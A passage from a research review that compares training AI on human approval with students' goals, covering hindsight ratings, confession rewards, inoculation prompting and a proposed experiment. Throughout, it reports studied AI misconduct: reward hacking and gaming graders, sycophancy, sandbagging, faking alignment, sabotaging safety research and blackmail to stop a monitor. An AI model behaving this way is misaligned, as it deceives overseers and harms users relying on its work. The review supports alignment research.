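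Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the two finished assistants. Ratings ran from 1 to 5. Value was −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
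| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the assistant trained on immediate ratings and the one trained on hindsight equally well until they found out what they had bought. This is strong evidence that the timing of ratings can matter, at least when the outcome is soon clear. Training on hindsight also helped a little on other tasks. On a set of tests for false statements, the original model scored 0.44, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the one trained on hindsight 0.50. Sycophancy fell only slightly.

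The method works because nothing the assistant says can change whether the television has an 8K screen. Even an inaccurate simulation can help if it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. If the simulation treated the assistant's claims as true, the assistant could still raise its rating by making false ones.

Even real outcomes can mislead raters. A person advised to take antibiotics for a cold will usually feel better within a couple of weeks, as they would have without them, and may then rate the advice highly. To judge this advice, the rater needs to know what would have happened otherwise. A simulation could show that, but only if its designers included it. The shop also gave non-buyers no further information, so an assistant that talked someone out of a good purchase would get few complaints in hindsight.

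The comparison with delayed tests is also loose. A delayed test reveals whether a student crammed and then forgot the material. A model doesn't forget its answer while the user tries out the advice, so delaying the rating helps the rater judge the advice but doesn't test the model's memory.

### Rewarding admissions separately

In Mueller and Dweck's experiment, the kind of praise children received affected how honestly they reported their scores. But the researchers didn't test giving children separate credit for reporting their own faults.

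OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such a scheme for a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a further message prompts it to list what the answer should have achieved, judge whether it did, and report any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this confession for honesty. The score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives more for admitting it.

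In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the chance that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess averaged 4.4%. This seems to be a share of all answers, not only those that broke instructions. For example, if the model had broken its instructions in 20% of its answers, it would have failed to confess to 22% of those violations.

One experiment deliberately used a grader that was bad at counting words, and asked the model to write sentences of exact lengths. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words, which often fooled the grader. The same grader also judged the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

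*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might happen. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while cheating passes them 50% of the time, so cheating earns more reward. In the confession, a lie might again succeed 50% of the time, but the model now has the easier option of pointing to the line of code that cheats, which the grader can check. If this convinces the grader more than half the time, honesty earns more reward in the confession.

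This argument depends on the model knowing what it did wrong. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion. A model that gave a user the antibiotics timetable to please them could admit doing so, but one that believed antibiotics cure colds would have nothing to confess. Confessions are therefore weak evidence of whether the model understands the task, although they could help a developer find cases where it knew its answer was wrong.

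A later round of training made admissions more common when bad behaviour had occurred and had little effect on how often they appeared when it hadn't. Results got worse on the test for deliberate underperformance. Barak and colleagues found that in most of these cases the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well. A model might learn to admit the visible fault and leave out the embarrassing reason. They also note that a model may confess honestly when asked about a problem but leave out others that nobody thought to ask about.

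OpenAI describes confessions as a way to find bad behaviour, not to prevent it. The model has a reason to confess honestly because its confession is graded separately from its answer, and punishing it for what it admits would end that separation. DeepSeekMath-V2 takes a middle course by giving its model some credit for admitting that a proof is flawed but much more for writing a good one. This works when a verifier can find the flaw anyway, but confessions are more useful when the grader would otherwise miss it.

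### Rewarding improvement

A teacher who wanted a mastery-oriented class could mark students on how much they improve, which would give weaker students a chance to do well. But students could then raise their marks by doing badly on the first test, and a student who already knew the material would have little to gain.

Machine learning researchers use a similar quantity called learning progress, which is the learner's later success rate on a task minus its earlier one. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) used it to choose what a model should practise next, rather than to grade its attempts. The reward for each attempt still depended only on success.

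The model worked in a small text world where it could pick up objects, grow plants and feed animals. Of its 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, such as growing a plant with no water available. If its success at growing plants rises from 30% to 55% while its success at picking things up rises from 95% to 96%, its progress is 0.25 on the first and 0.01 on the second. It will then practise growing plants about 25 times as often as picking things up, apart from some random choices. The model makes no progress on impossible goals, so it seldom practises them.

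With so many goals, measuring success on each one would take too long. MAGELLAN instead learns to predict the success rate from the wording of a goal, so practice on one goal also updates the estimates for similar ones. It was the only method to reach 90% success on every type of goal without an expert first sorting the goals into groups, though a method that used expert groups learned faster. The language model had 248 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

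Choosing goals by progress doesn't always help much. In an older grid-world experiment in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (Veeriah, Oh and Singh, 2018), a model that chose goals by progress was ahead early in training, but one that chose at random had caught up by about three million steps. Choosing at random probably does worse when most goals are impossible, as in Gaven's world.

People seem to use progress in a similar way. Gaven and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could choose freely among activities tracked their own progress and used it to decide what to work on. They also cite tutoring software that uses progress to choose exercises for each student. This evidence supports using improvement to guide practice, but it isn't evidence for grading improvement.

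The formula in MAGELLAN would make a poor grade for another reason. It uses the absolute size of the change, so a fall from 80% to 50% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 80%. This is sensible for choosing what to practise, because a model should return to a skill it is forgetting. But using the formula as a grade would reward the model for forgetting a skill and learning it again.

Learning progress also depends on how the developer measures success. In the text world, the developer can check whether a plant has grown. If success meant a rater's approval, the model would practise most wherever approval was changing fastest, whether it was learning to explain things clearly or to make wrong answers sound convincing.

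## Would telling the model the purpose of a task change what it learns?

Telling a model what a task is for can change what it learns, even when the reward stays the same. The instruction that has worked best gives the model permission to cheat, which would sound strange in a classroom. The benefit is less secure than it first seemed, because the bad behaviour often returns when a later prompt resembles the training prompt.

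### Classrooms that emphasise mastery

A teacher can change what students think an exam is for without changing the exam. Carole Ames, building on work by Joyce Epstein, described six parts of classroom life, known by the acronym TARGET, that teachers can adjust to emphasise mastery.

| Part | What a mastery-focused teacher does |
|---|---|
| Task | Sets varied work at a suitable difficulty and explains why it is worth doing |
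| Authority | Gives students some say in what they do and how they do it |
| Recognition | Praises effort and progress, preferably in private |
| Grouping | Mixes students of different abilities instead of ranking them |
| Evaluation | Judges students on their improvement and lets them correct mistakes |
| Time | Lets students work at different speeds |

*Motivational climate interventions in physical education* (Braithwaite, Spray and Warburton, 2011) pooled studies of school programmes based on this framework. These programmes are a poor test of whether a stated purpose matters, because a teacher who follows the whole framework changes the marking as well as the stated purpose, and any benefit could come from the marking. Pupils can also often see for themselves whether they have improved at a sport, which is harder with an essay.

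Some of the climate experiments pooled by Noordzij and colleagues come closer, because they changed only the cues about an activity's purpose. As a group, however, those experiments showed no significant benefit from mastery goals.

### Do students who want to learn cheat less?

Copying the answers to algebra problems may help a student who wants a high mark, but not one who wants to understand algebra. *Elucidating the associations between achievement goals and academic dishonesty* (Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues, 2023) combined 163 results from 33 studies with 19,787 participants. Students with stronger mastery goals were less dishonest, as expected. Performance goals showed signs of a link with more dishonesty in studies that measured behaviour or intentions, but not in studies that asked students whether they had cheated.

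The studies relied heavily on self-reports, which may conceal the link between caring about looking able and cheating, because students who care about looking able have a reason to hide their cheating, even on a questionnaire. Most of the studies were also correlational and measured students' own goals more often than what their class emphasised, so they can't show that a teacher who emphasised mastery would reduce cheating. For example, students who find a subject easy may both enjoy learning it and have little need to cheat.

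The experimental evidence is more limited. Students cheated less, at least in the short term, when researchers assigned them a mastery goal in a way that supported their autonomy.

Another meta-analysis, *Student Motivation and Academic Dishonesty* (Krou, 2019), is more directly relevant to explaining a task's purpose. It found less dishonesty among students who saw their work as useful, and more among students who had performance-approach goals or lacked motivation altogether. *Academic cheating, achievement orientations, and culture values* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined 80 studies from 27 countries and found that the links between goals and cheating varied with a country's cultural values, so the same explanation may not work everywhere.

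### Changing the instructions but not the reward

The closest equivalent in AI training is inoculation prompting. Suppose a developer's training data contains many answers like the antibiotics timetable, which please the user but are wrong, and replacing them may cost too much. The developer instead keeps the answers and adds an instruction to each training prompt to agree with the user regardless of the facts. After training, the developer removes the instruction and tests the model with ordinary prompts.

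Two teams published this method in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained small models on example answers that combined a useful skill with a bad habit. In one experiment, every example was a program that passed the one visible test by returning the expected value but would fail on other inputs. Some copies of the model were trained with prompts that contained only the problem and the test. Other copies were trained with prompts that also included an instruction, such as "write code that works only on this test."

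When the researchers removed the instruction, the inoculated copies wrote more correct programs and hard-coded fewer answers than the other copies. With two of the four instructions, they also did better than the original model, although they had learned only from hacks. Wichers and colleagues think the inoculated copies still learned correct syntax and got practice at following instructions.

Changing the prompt alone didn't explain the result. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, helped much less. Training as usual and then asking for a general solution only at test time also helped much less.

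Wichers and colleagues also tested sycophancy by training a model on conversations in which a user offered a correct solution to a problem about greatest common divisors, and the assistant praised the user before working through it. Because the user was always right in these conversations, the model learned to agree with wrong solutions too. Telling the model during training that the user's solution was correct usually reduced this sycophancy, but slightly lowered the model's accuracy on the problems.

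The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made it much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced later praise but had little effect on agreement with wrong answers.

The more strongly an instruction produced the bad behaviour before training, the better it generally worked, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four comparisons. In a fifth, the original model did not follow the instructions, so its behaviour could not be used to predict which would work. A developer also has to know what the bad behaviour is before writing an instruction to produce it.

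The second team, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), gave a simpler demonstration in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the prompt described the capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

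Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of misbehaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice on other subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour, though the model still learned to write insecure code. A placebo prompt that closely resembled a working one but didn't mention the errors in the code had no such effect.

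*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar result for three models. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% of answers to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that described the bad trait worked better than placebos.

### When reward hacking spreads

The models in these experiments learned from example answers, but in 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation during reinforcement learning. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the team trained models on programming tasks whose checks could be fooled. Models that learned to reward hack also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and faked agreement with their training. When the team told models in a system prompt that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still did it but did not develop this wider misconduct. Inoculation was the most reliable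 of the remedies the team tried.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3, an open model, on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. Models that learned to hack became more likely to misbehave in other situations, for example by blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system. When the training prompt said that hacking counted as aligned behaviour, the models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that never learned to.

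Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, found no clear benefit from inoculation. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained several open models that reliably learned to hack but became misaligned only inconsistently. They then trained one of the smaller models with six different prompts, some forbidding hacking and some inviting it. The model learned to hack under all six, and soonest when the prompt invited it. Inoculated models had the highest misalignment scores on two of the tests. Each prompt had only one training run, so this is weak evidence that inoculation does harm, but it does show that the method can't be relied on for every model.

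Permission to hack may lead the model to hack more while it is writing its answers. In a related method, recontextualization, the model answers under one prompt, and the developer then trains it as though it had answered under another. Tan and colleagues report that Azarbal and colleagues (2025) reduced reward hacking this way during reinforcement learning.

Mallen, a researcher who worked with Wichers, suggests that a prompt giving general permission to cheat can work when a model learns from its own answers to that prompt, but not when the answers came from another prompt or another model. In those last two cases, the developer may have to describe the particular cheat.

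### What a rewarded cheat is evidence of

One explanation of inoculation is that the prompt changes which trait the model's rewarded cheating suggests. Similarly, when a student copies an answer, it suggests dishonesty if the teacher has forbidden copying, but only that the student follows instructions if the teacher asked the class to copy it.

Suppose a model could turn out to be either a cooperative assistant or a cheat, and the chance that it is a cheat starts at 10%. Without permission, the cooperative assistant takes a shortcut on 1% of tasks and the cheat on 50%. After one shortcut, the chance that the model is a cheat becomes

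$$\frac{0.10\times0.50}{0.10\times0.50+0.90\times0.01}\approx 85\%$$

If the prompt includes a request for the shortcut, each might take it half the time. Taking the shortcut then isn't evidence of which of the two the model is, so the chance stays at 10%. Training may strengthen whichever character best explains the rewarded answers, though it doesn't literally perform this calculation.

Tan and colleagues offer a more mechanical explanation, that inoculation makes the training answers more probable. When a model learns from an example, the push on the internal score of each correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If a hard-coded answer starts with a token of probability 0.02, and the instruction raises that probability to 0.90, then 1 − p falls from 0.98 to 0.10. This leaves less pressure on the model to change in ways that would also affect its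 behaviour under other prompts.

To test whether the prompt's meaning mattered, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then kept the model from learning Spanish about as well as a direct description did. A prompt can therefore work through what a model has learned to associate with it, though the effect was weaker with Alice, an assistant who wrote in capitals.

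At least one of the method's developers has also changed their mind about why it works. In a forum discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the Wichers project recalls the original theory that the model would stay obedient because its instructions matched what training rewarded. The member now thinks the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training answers, so training does not strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

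Teachers who forbid cheating can usually enforce the rule by refusing to give marks for work they know a student copied. A developer who can't detect a cheat will reward it even if the prompt forbids it. In their main experiments, Golechha and colleagues told models not to use the shortcuts, and the models learned to use them anyway. Forbidding a cheat and then rewarding it may also teach a model that ignoring instructions gets rewarded.

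For the same reason, giving a model the same mastery message that teachers give students could backfire. If a developer tells a model that the purpose of a task is understanding and then rewards a cheat, the model learns to cheat against the stated purpose. Telling the model that cheating is allowed avoids that conflict, but it would be a bad policy for a school. Students would remember that the teacher had once allowed copying, whereas a developer can later delete the permission from the prompt and hope that its effect disappears too.

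### When the bad behaviour comes back

Deleting the line doesn't always remove its influence. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When they asked the model its name in the format of those answers, it said Hitler 31% of the time. Including the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training mostly prevented this. But when the researchers restored that instruction at test time, the model said Hitler almost every time. It often did so even when they told it never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt left fewer triggers, so the wording matters here too.

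The danger was smaller when a model learned from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for false answers. When they used the same prompt with questions on other subjects, the model gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time if it had learned from its own false answers and 22% if it had learned from another model's. Learning from its own answers also removed the problem under prompts similar or opposite to the original. But Qwen3-32B, an open model, did not benefit in the same way.

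*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine bad behaviour to an invented word, but mentioning a related English word, "quarantine", in the test prompt still raised the model's misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly brought back a suppressed behaviour also produced internal activity more like that of the original inoculation prompt. Measuring this similarity may help developers find such triggers.

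Some of the apparent benefit may not come from the prompt's meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a model can tie what it learns to any fixed text in its training prompts. In one experiment, removing an irrelevant sentence after training partly or fully suppressed some of the learned traits. In another, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, while using thousands of rewordings of an inoculation prompt removed its benefit.

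The placebo comparisons by Tan and colleagues suggest that meaning matters as well. Riché and Warncke couldn't say how much of the benefit comes from each cause, and the split seems to vary between experiments. Their estimates are rough because they used weaker models and one training run per result.

### Explaining why honesty matters

A teacher who explains why copying is wrong hopes students will still behave honestly in another class. Developers can try something similar by training a model on written principles, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution. With inoculation, developers tell a model what is acceptable in one task, whereas written principles are supposed to apply across tasks and survive later training.

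Jose and Stastny tested whether an explanation can change what a model learns afterwards. They trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful for helping developers find and fix weaknesses. The model defended this view in debates and, by the usual tests, believed it.

The researchers then trained the model with the same flawed programming rewards. The four models that had first been trained on the documents ended with misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five hacking models that hadn't. The explanation changed how the models described hacking but worsened their wider misconduct, which a similar message in the prompt during training had prevented.

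Documents did work when they taught a new association. After training on documents that described reward hackers as tending to judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to hack gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that overriding an association the model already has, such as the one between cheating and bad character, is harder. They used only one base model, and their set of documents was probably small compared with those companies use to train models on a constitution.

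Their experiment also taught the model that hacking was acceptable, which differs from teaching it why honesty matters. More direct evidence is mixed. Jose and Stastny cite work at OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues (2026), in which the benefits of training on documents about alignment often disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training. They also cite Khursheed and colleagues (2026), who found that adding synthetic documents to training on constitution-based conversations brought no improvement.

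A model that can explain why honesty matters may therefore still learn to cheat when cheating earns a reward.

### Better answers or different wording

*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* shows that a change in wording can look like learning. The researchers rebuilt the greatest-common-divisor test so that models couldn't rely on shortcuts, then tried 16 inoculation prompts in two positions, with four training runs each. Placing the prompt after the user's message reduced agreement with false answers by an average of 20.9 percentage points, and by as much as 55.3 points for one prompt.

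Yet the model genuinely corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses in every condition. It refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's false answer. A developer who measured only agreement would have thought the training had worked.

To show that a stated purpose changed learning, a researcher would have to find more correct work under ordinary prompts. In the antibiotics example, the model would have to say that antibiotics don't treat colds and offer advice that does help, not merely drop the phrase "great idea." The improvement should also hold when the test prompt resembles the training prompt, and be larger than in a copy trained with an irrelevant instruction. Jose and Stastny's results suggest a harder test in which the model is trained on a new flawed reward to see whether the stated purpose still affects what it learns.

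Some instructions could improve a model's work and still leave it focused on its grader. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes small experiments that label training tasks by how they will be evaluated, to get models to behave as they would under stronger oversight. If a model trained this way works carefully on tasks labeled as strictly checked, it may only have learned to respond to the label. Researchers would also need to test it on tasks labeled as unchecked.

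## What experiment would test the comparison directly?

The most direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same tasks, varying only where the reward comes from and how much the grader can check. Researchers have run parts of this experiment, but usually with other models in place of human raters, or with several changes at once. Anyone running the full test would also need to decide in advance which results count against the comparison, because the result of a similar experiment on students was the opposite of what its author predicted.

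### Four kinds of reward

Fixing short programs suits this experiment because a computer can check whether a program works, while a person can easily miss a bug. Each time, a user shows the model a program, says that it works and asks the model to tidy it. Some of the programs have a bug that ordinary inputs don't reveal. For example, a program for finding the largest number in a list might start with 0 as the largest and replace it whenever a bigger number comes up. It gives the right answer for 3, 7 and 2, but for −5 and −2 it returns 0. The model can please the user by tidying the program and leaving the bug in, but a correct reply fixes the bug and tells the user about it.

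Every copy of the model would see the whole problem. Only the grading would differ.

| Source of reward | Grader can check little | Grader can check fully |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | People approve or reject the reply after seeing the results of two easy tests | People approve or reject the reply after seeing the results of every test |
| Correctness | The program passes two easy tests | The program passes every test |

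For the two approval conditions, researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's decisions and give each model the test results its raters saw. Raters should judge one reply at a time, because if they saw two side by side, a reply that explained the bug would alert them to the problem in the other.

The conflict items are the buggy programs where raters who see only two test results approve the pleasing reply more often than the correct one. Raters who see every result may well prefer the correction, so researchers should select these items using the less informed raters and then test every model on the same set. They should also confirm the preference with a new group of these raters, since some items will qualify by chance.

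Approval might also teach less because it is wrong more often than a full set of tests. A fifth arm (a group of training runs with the same treatment) would check this by rewarding correctness but flipping some labels at random, as often as the less informed reward model gets them wrong. If this arm did as badly on conflict items as the approval arm, the error rate would be enough to explain the damage, without appealing to what raters like.

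### What existing experiments cover

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, compared training on a judge's approval with training on correctness, using the same algorithm and the same school mathematics problems. The judge was a copy of the model and had no answer key. Training on its verdicts raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Training on correctness raised accuracy by 3 percentage points and did not inflate the judge's acceptance rate.

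A new experiment should use problems that the model initially gets right about half the time. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. A model that could reason started at 84% accuracy, and after training its acceptance rate exceeded its accuracy by only about 9 points, because it gave few wrong answers for the judge to accept.

Zhou also improved the judge's checking without giving it the correct answer. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to work the problem out again. This setup is close to the approval condition with full checking, although the judge was a model rather than a person.

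Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, came closer to a full design by training two small models against several judges, in 12 combinations. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points, but the judges accepted more answers in all 11 combinations where Wang measured this. Judges that started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones generally ended up accepting fewer wrong ones. Wang varied the judges' ability but not what they could see.

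Wang's control runs, which rewarded correct answers, raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, but the smaller model's gain of 2.2 points was indistinguishable from zero. The smaller model's failure to improve under a judge is therefore weak evidence about approval, because that model hardly improved when rewarded for correct answers either. Before comparing the arms, researchers should confirm that the model can learn the task from a full check.

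They should also measure accuracy both on randomly sampled answers and when the model always chooses its most likely next word. In two of Wang's combinations, the first measure rose by 13 and 23 points in the first 50 steps, while the second barely changed. The models had mostly become more consistent in giving their usual answers, but a researcher who looked only at sampled answers might have concluded that approval had taught them mathematics.

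Zhou and Wang's control runs cover the condition in which a full check rewards correct answers. Wen and colleagues used a partial check, rewarding programs for passing two easy tests. The language-model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* is a cleaner example. The model had to replace every digit in a string using a table, but the checker looked only at the last pair, so a response that got only the end right could earn full reward. The researchers kept the true labels separate and started all methods from the same checkpoint, with five runs each.

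The corrected reading experiment by Chandna and colleagues changed what both the model and the grader could see. The main experiment still missing would therefore reward the model based on people's approval, always give it the facts, and vary only the raters' access to them.

Limiting what a judge can see doesn't always do harm. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports a benefit from optimising for persuasion in debates where both debaters had read a text and the judge saw only their arguments. This may be because an opponent who has read the text can challenge an invented quotation, whereas someone rating a single reply has no opponent to help them.

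### Keeping the rewards comparable

A model can also learn more from a more finely graded reward, because partial credit shows which attempt came closest even when every attempt fails. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compared a pass-or-fail reward with one that gave partial credit for each condition a checker could prove. After the same number of training steps, success at writing code was 71.0% with the pass-or-fail reward and 93.5% with partial credit.

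If the approval arms received a score from 0 to 1 and the correctness arms only a pass or fail, approval would have an unfair advantage. The simplest fix is to make every reward a pass or fail. Researchers should then give each arm equal compute, meaning the same prompts, number of replies and training steps. They should also compare the arms at equal distances from the starting model, because one reward may change the model faster than another.

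### Adding comments, audits and a purpose

The three interventions belong in the arm where raters see only two tests, since this is where they have the most damage to prevent.

In the comments arm, raters would write a sentence about each reply, and the model would learn from revisions based on those sentences. Writing a comment takes longer than giving a verdict, so researchers should report the raters' hours as well as the computing time. The comments may not help much with hidden bugs, because these raters can't see the bugs either.

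For the changed grading rule, researchers could audit some of the replies with the full set of tests and penalise those that fail. Auditing half the replies with a penalty of 1 gives a bad reply an average penalty of 0.5, and so does auditing 5% of them with a penalty of 10. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that frequent, mild audits improved quality, as rated by another model, while rare, severe ones with the same expected penalty barely did. Frequent, mild audits are therefore better to try, although they require running the full tests on more replies.

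In the purpose arm, researchers would add a sentence to every training prompt stating that the user needs a program that works on all inputs, and would keep the reward the same. A control arm would get an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Researchers would remove both sentences before testing, because encouragement can improve performance without any learning. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), a motivating prompt raised performance and a demotivating one lowered it, though models given the motivating prompt still performed well below their capabilities.

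### Do the tests measure understanding?

Accuracy on conflict items shows whether a model can resist a pleasing error, but the model could do this by learning to look for one familiar bug. Several recent papers question whether high scores show understanding at all. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that exams work for people because people misunderstand ideas in a limited number of ways. For example, a student who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. The same exam is valid for models only if they misunderstand ideas in the same ways people do.

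"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. The definitions were right 94% of the time. But models that had defined a concept correctly still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example, and misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would get 50% wrong. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. Those models are now old and current ones may do much better, but the argument about exams still applies.

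For the programming task, researchers could ask the model to name an input on which the user's program fails and to predict what its own version will return. They would then run both programs to check its claims. If the model explains why the starting value can't be 0 but leaves it at 0 in its own version, its explanation doesn't match its answer.

Testing transfer requires altered problems. One could use a program that finds the best day's profit and fails when every day made a loss. A harder one could use a program that finds the smallest number but starts from 1,000, so it fails when every number is above 1,000. The underlying mistake is the same, but replacing 0 won't fix the second program.

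If scores fall on altered problems, the new versions may simply be harder. Arghal and colleagues kept the difficulty of their mazes the same by reflecting, rotating or transposing each grid, or by swapping the start and the goal. The model did about equally well on all of these versions. But the same model sometimes collected a useless key, so passing such a test doesn't rule out a misleading habit. Researchers need some alterations that keep the difficulty fixed and others that make a learned habit fail.

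*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that models with strong scores on established tests struggled with tasks in invented languages. It suggests that some established tests don't measure the abilities they name. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) examines what justifies saying that a model has "mathematical reasoning abilities". *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes checking whether a test's results correlate with those of tests of similar abilities, and only with those. In this experiment, training runs with better transfer should also produce explanations that match the models' answers more often. If the transfer scores instead tracked reply length, they would be measuring the wrong thing.

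To measure calibration, researchers could ask the model for the probability that its program passes every test, then score the answer by its squared error. If the program fails, 90% confidence gives an error of 0.81 and 60% confidence gives 0.36. This measure would detect whether an approval-trained model sounds more certain without being right more often, as it might.

The last measure is how the model's behavior changes with what the prompt says about the grader. Some test prompts would mention no grader. Others would say that a reviewer will read the reply without running the code, that every test will run, or that the reviewer marks down any change to the user's program. That last preference should not appear in training. Training with different graders can also produce different habits. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, models learned to invent specific details under one reward model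 and to deflect under another.

### A warning from students

*The Effect of Achievement Goals on Self-Explanation and Transfer* (Belenky, 2013) reports a similar experiment on people. Belenky assigned each of 105 university students one of three goals as they learned basic statistics: to develop their understanding (the mastery goal), to do better than other participants, or to avoid doing worse. He then gave them a new problem that required what they had learned. He expected the mastery group to do best, because students who want to understand the material should explain it to themselves more.

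| Assigned goal | Solved the transfer problem | Average number of self-explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery | 49% | 3.62 |
| Performance-approach | 69% | 3.66 |
| Performance-avoidance | 83% | 3.57 |

The mastery group did worst, and significantly worse than the avoidance group. 94% of students correctly identified the goal they had been given, so the result wasn't due to students ignoring their goals. The number of self-explanations also didn't predict who would solve the problem.

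Before the experiment, only five of the 35 students in the mastery group earned any credit on a matching problem, compared with 15 and 13 in the other two groups. Belenky found the same pattern after excluding students who had earned credit, so this difference probably doesn't explain the result. Using copies of one model would at least avoid such differences, because the copies start out identical.

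Belenky's explanation is that the transfer problem was too similar to what students had just studied. Many reached it within ten minutes of a worked example that showed the method. Eighteen students, ten of them from the avoidance group, referred back to that example aloud while solving the problem, and 17 of the 18 got it right. Students who wanted to avoid a bad result had good reason to find and apply a method that worked. A model could do the same on a test that changed only the names and numbers, so the altered problems must include some that the method learned in training can't solve.

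The result also came from one short session, and other kinds of learning may respond differently. But another study also failed to find the expected advantage. *What is the role of motivation in procedural and conceptual physics learning?* (Boden, Kuo and colleagues, 2017) followed 76 sixth-grade pupils through lessons on force and motion. Neither mastery nor performance goals predicted how well they later understood the concepts or carried out the calculations. If approval-trained models did transfer less well, that would match the theory's predictions for students better than it would match these students' results.

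### What would refute the comparison

The explanations of approval-seeking make different predictions about buggy programs once researchers change what the model is told about its grader.

| Reward in training | Separate habits | Grader-reading | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, two tests visible | Keeps hidden bugs under any grader | Keeps hidden bugs, but fixes more when told that every test will run | Fixes bugs under any grader |
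| Approval, all tests visible | Fixes familiar bugs under any grader | Fixes bugs, but fewer when told that nobody will run the code | Fixes familiar and new bugs under any grader |
| Passing two tests | Handles simple inputs under any grader | Aims at whichever tests it expects | Fixes bugs under any grader |
| Passing all tests | Fixes familiar bugs under any grader | Fixes bugs, but fewer when it expects a weaker check | Fixes familiar and new bugs under any grader |

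If training on approval makes models like students who want to look able, it should lower accuracy on conflict items when raters see little and do much less harm when they see everything. The prediction would be false for this task if the model learned the task from a full check and did just as well on conflict items when trained on approval from poorly informed raters.

The comparison would fail in a more interesting way if the two-test reward did as much damage as approval from people who saw two tests. The problem would then be narrow grading, whether or not anyone's opinion was involved, and "seeking approval" would be a misleading description of it.

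If training on approval did cause extra damage but the model behaved the same way under every grader, it would have learned habits rather than an aim. The comparison would still describe the model's answers, but not why it gave them. If the model also catered to the reviewer who dislikes changes, whose taste it never encountered in training, that would be evidence of grader-reading. Even this wouldn't prove that the model aims for approval, since it may only be treating the reviewer's taste as an instruction.

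Researchers should decide beforehand how small a difference would be negligible, say 5 points. They should conclude that there is no meaningful effect only if the whole confidence interval lies between -5 and 5 points, not merely because they failed to find a difference.

### How many questions and how many runs

Suppose one arm gets 50% of conflict items right and another gets 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

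$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.50(1-0.50)+0.55(1-0.55)]}{(0.55-0.50)^2}\approx 1{,}560$$

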